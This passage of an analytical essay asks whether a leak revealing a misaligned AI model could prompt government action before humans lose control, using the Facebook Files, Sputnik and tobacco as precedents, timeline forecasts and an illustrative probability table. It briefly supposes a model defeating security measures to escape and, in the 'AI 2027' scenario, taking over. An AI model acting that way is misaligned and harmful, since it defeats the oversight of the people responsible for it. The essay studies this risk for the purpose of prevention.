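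*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* is more hopeful about extreme cases. If a company caught a model defeating security measures in a way that made sense only as an escape attempt, that would show the model was both capable and misaligned. Milder behavior would be too easy to explain innocently. *Preparing for a warning shot* treats this ambiguity as a reason to plan ahead. AI has developed unevenly enough that a public warning before a catastrophe now seems likelier than early writers assumed, but hardly anyone is planning for one, especially an ambiguous one.

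A government can also take a warning seriously and do the opposite of what the person giving it wants. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* uses the Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched in October 1957, to argue that institutions respond to shocks more than to forecasts. Americans had known about Soviet science for years without worrying much, but by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget was three times what it had been before Sputnik. The government responded quickly, but by racing harder. The Times article about Agent-4 reports that the model can do most white-collar jobs, and a President might well conclude that America needs more of it.

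### Haugen's own verdict

Haugen spent much of 2026 answering questions about what her leak had achieved, partly because *The Social Reckoning*, a film about it, came out in October. She told El País in June that Facebook seemed to take the leak seriously for about two years, hiring more safety staff and building new systems. Then Elon Musk bought Twitter, fired its safety and moderation teams and appeared to suffer no consequences, and other companies followed him. She thought "we may be worse off today than when I leaked the documents".

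She said this before Meta's settlement in August. In October, after the settlement, the journalist Carole Cadwalladr (2026) wrote in *We have a $1tn company acting desperate* that "less than nothing" had happened since 2021 to hold Facebook to account. Her claim is hard to reconcile with a court order that limits how long teenagers can use Instagram. It is more defensible as a complaint about individuals, since no Facebook executive is known to have paid a personal penalty over the leaked research.

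Haugen attributes the delay to the fact that Meta loses nothing by waiting. In April she predicted that the company would not settle until a judge forced it to (Jahn 2026, *Meta will complain for as long as it can*). She was nearly right, as Meta settled eight days into a trial. She also noticed that Meta had announced private accounts and parental controls for teenagers in the autumn of 2024, when Australia was threatening to ban children from social media. She thinks the company moved that fast because it was nervous about losing users, and a leak alone poses no such threat.

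She expects lawsuits to push Congress into acting, as she believes they did with tobacco, but Congress was slow to act on tobacco. Newspapers published leaked documents from the cigarette company Brown & Williamson in 1994. Forty-six states settled with the industry in November 1998, about four and a half years later, which is close to the time it took with Meta. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes until June 2009, more than ten years after the settlement. If Congress took as long after the Meta settlement, it would pass a social media law in 2037.

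Haugen blames Mark Zuckerberg less than many of her admirers do. Connor (2026), in *Facebook whistleblower*, quotes her as saying that he isn't evil. Society spent about 150 years working out how to govern physical products, and today anyone can test a mug for lead or crash a car into a wall. Nobody outside Facebook can examine its feed this way because each user sees a different one, so she keeps asking for transparency. In Reason's *Whistleblower Frances Haugen trashes Facebook's flawed fact-checkers* (2026), she also favors design changes over censorship and argues against sweeping bans on social media for minors. An AI model that a company uses only internally is even harder for outsiders to inspect than Facebook's feed.

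So she puts a lot of faith in insiders. In an interview about GZERO Media's *Whistleblowers & how to activate a new era of digital accountability*, she said that the gap between fast technology and slow governments would keep widening, and that the best way to narrow it was to encourage people to speak out and protect them when they did. She estimated to El País that for every Frances Haugen, a hundred people quietly get the right document to the right person. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* adds that AI companies might benefit from proper channels for complaints, which could address some concerns before employees took them to the press.

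Her own case suggests a limit to this. Whistleblowers help outsiders learn about a danger sooner, but most of the delay in her case came after outsiders knew. More whistleblowers would help most where an official already has the power to act on what they reveal.

### How much time there would be

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive several times. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. The group's next update brought the dates only slightly closer. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 reported unanimous agreement among its contributors that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027,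 unless somebody deliberately slowed development a great deal. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

There were 416 days between that update and the end of 2027. Suppose a leak had appeared on the day of the update and each kind of response had taken as long as it did in an earlier case.

| Response | Time it took | Finished by the end of 2027? |
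|---|---|---|
| Export order against Anthropic, after Amazon's call | About 1 day | Yes |
| California's chatbot law in force, after Meta's rules leaked | 140 days | Yes |
| Obama's limits on phone record searches | 226 days | Yes |
| FTC settlement over Cambridge Analytica | 16 months | No |
| Main duties under the EU's Digital Services Act, after the Facebook Files | 23 months | No |
| USA FREEDOM Act | 24 months | No |
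| Court order against Meta, after the Facebook Files | 4 years 11 months | No |

All three responses that would finish in time relied on an existing power or bill. Having one isn't enough, since the FTC already had an order against Facebook and still took 16 months.

The government would probably have less than 416 days to act, because nobody can leak evidence about a misaligned model until the model exists, which is likely to be near the end of that period. In *AI 2027* the article appears in October and humans have probably lost control by the end of December, at most 92 days later. Only the export order took less time than that. If the forecasts are five years too early, even the attorneys general would have time to finish, and the Facebook precedent would look much more reassuring. This is a real possibility, since the group's dates have moved by more than a year within a few months.

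### An illustration with numbers

The rough calculation below gives each of the five links a probability invented for illustration. Each probability is the chance that a link holds if the earlier ones have, in the case of a leak like OpenBrain's where the government has to rely on a new law or a lawsuit.

| Link | Assumed probability | Overall chance if this link were certain |
|---|---|---|
| The leak is believed | 70% | 7.2% |
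| It draws attention | 90% | 5.6% |
| A body with power takes it up | 80% | 6.3% |
| That body binds the company | 40% | 12.6% |
| It does so in time | 25% | 20.2% |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.25 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%. The estimate for belief is only 70% because the memo is circumstantial and the company would dispute it. The estimate for attention is 90% because the Facebook Files, Snowden's documents and Meta's chatbot rules all drew plenty of attention, though people are more likely to remember leaks that did.

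Timing affects the overall chance most. If the government were certain to act in time, the chance would quadruple to about 20%, whereas a leak that was certain to get attention would raise it by barely half a percentage point. The overall chance is a product of probabilities, so raising the smallest one to certainty increases it most. Someone who thinks belief is the least likely step, as Gwern might, would give it the lowest number and get a different answer.

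Suppose instead that the President already has a contract with the company or a statute he can use, and is willing to use it. The chance of binding the company might then be 70%, and the chance of doing so in time 80%. With the other numbers unchanged, the result is about 28%, more than five times the earlier figure. The sceptic and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about which of these two situations would exist when a leak happened.

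The 28% chance that the government gains a binding say in time doesn't account for whether it would use that say well. If the Oversight Committee's vote in *AI 2027* had a 50% chance of favoring a slowdown, the chance that the leak led to one would be about 14%.
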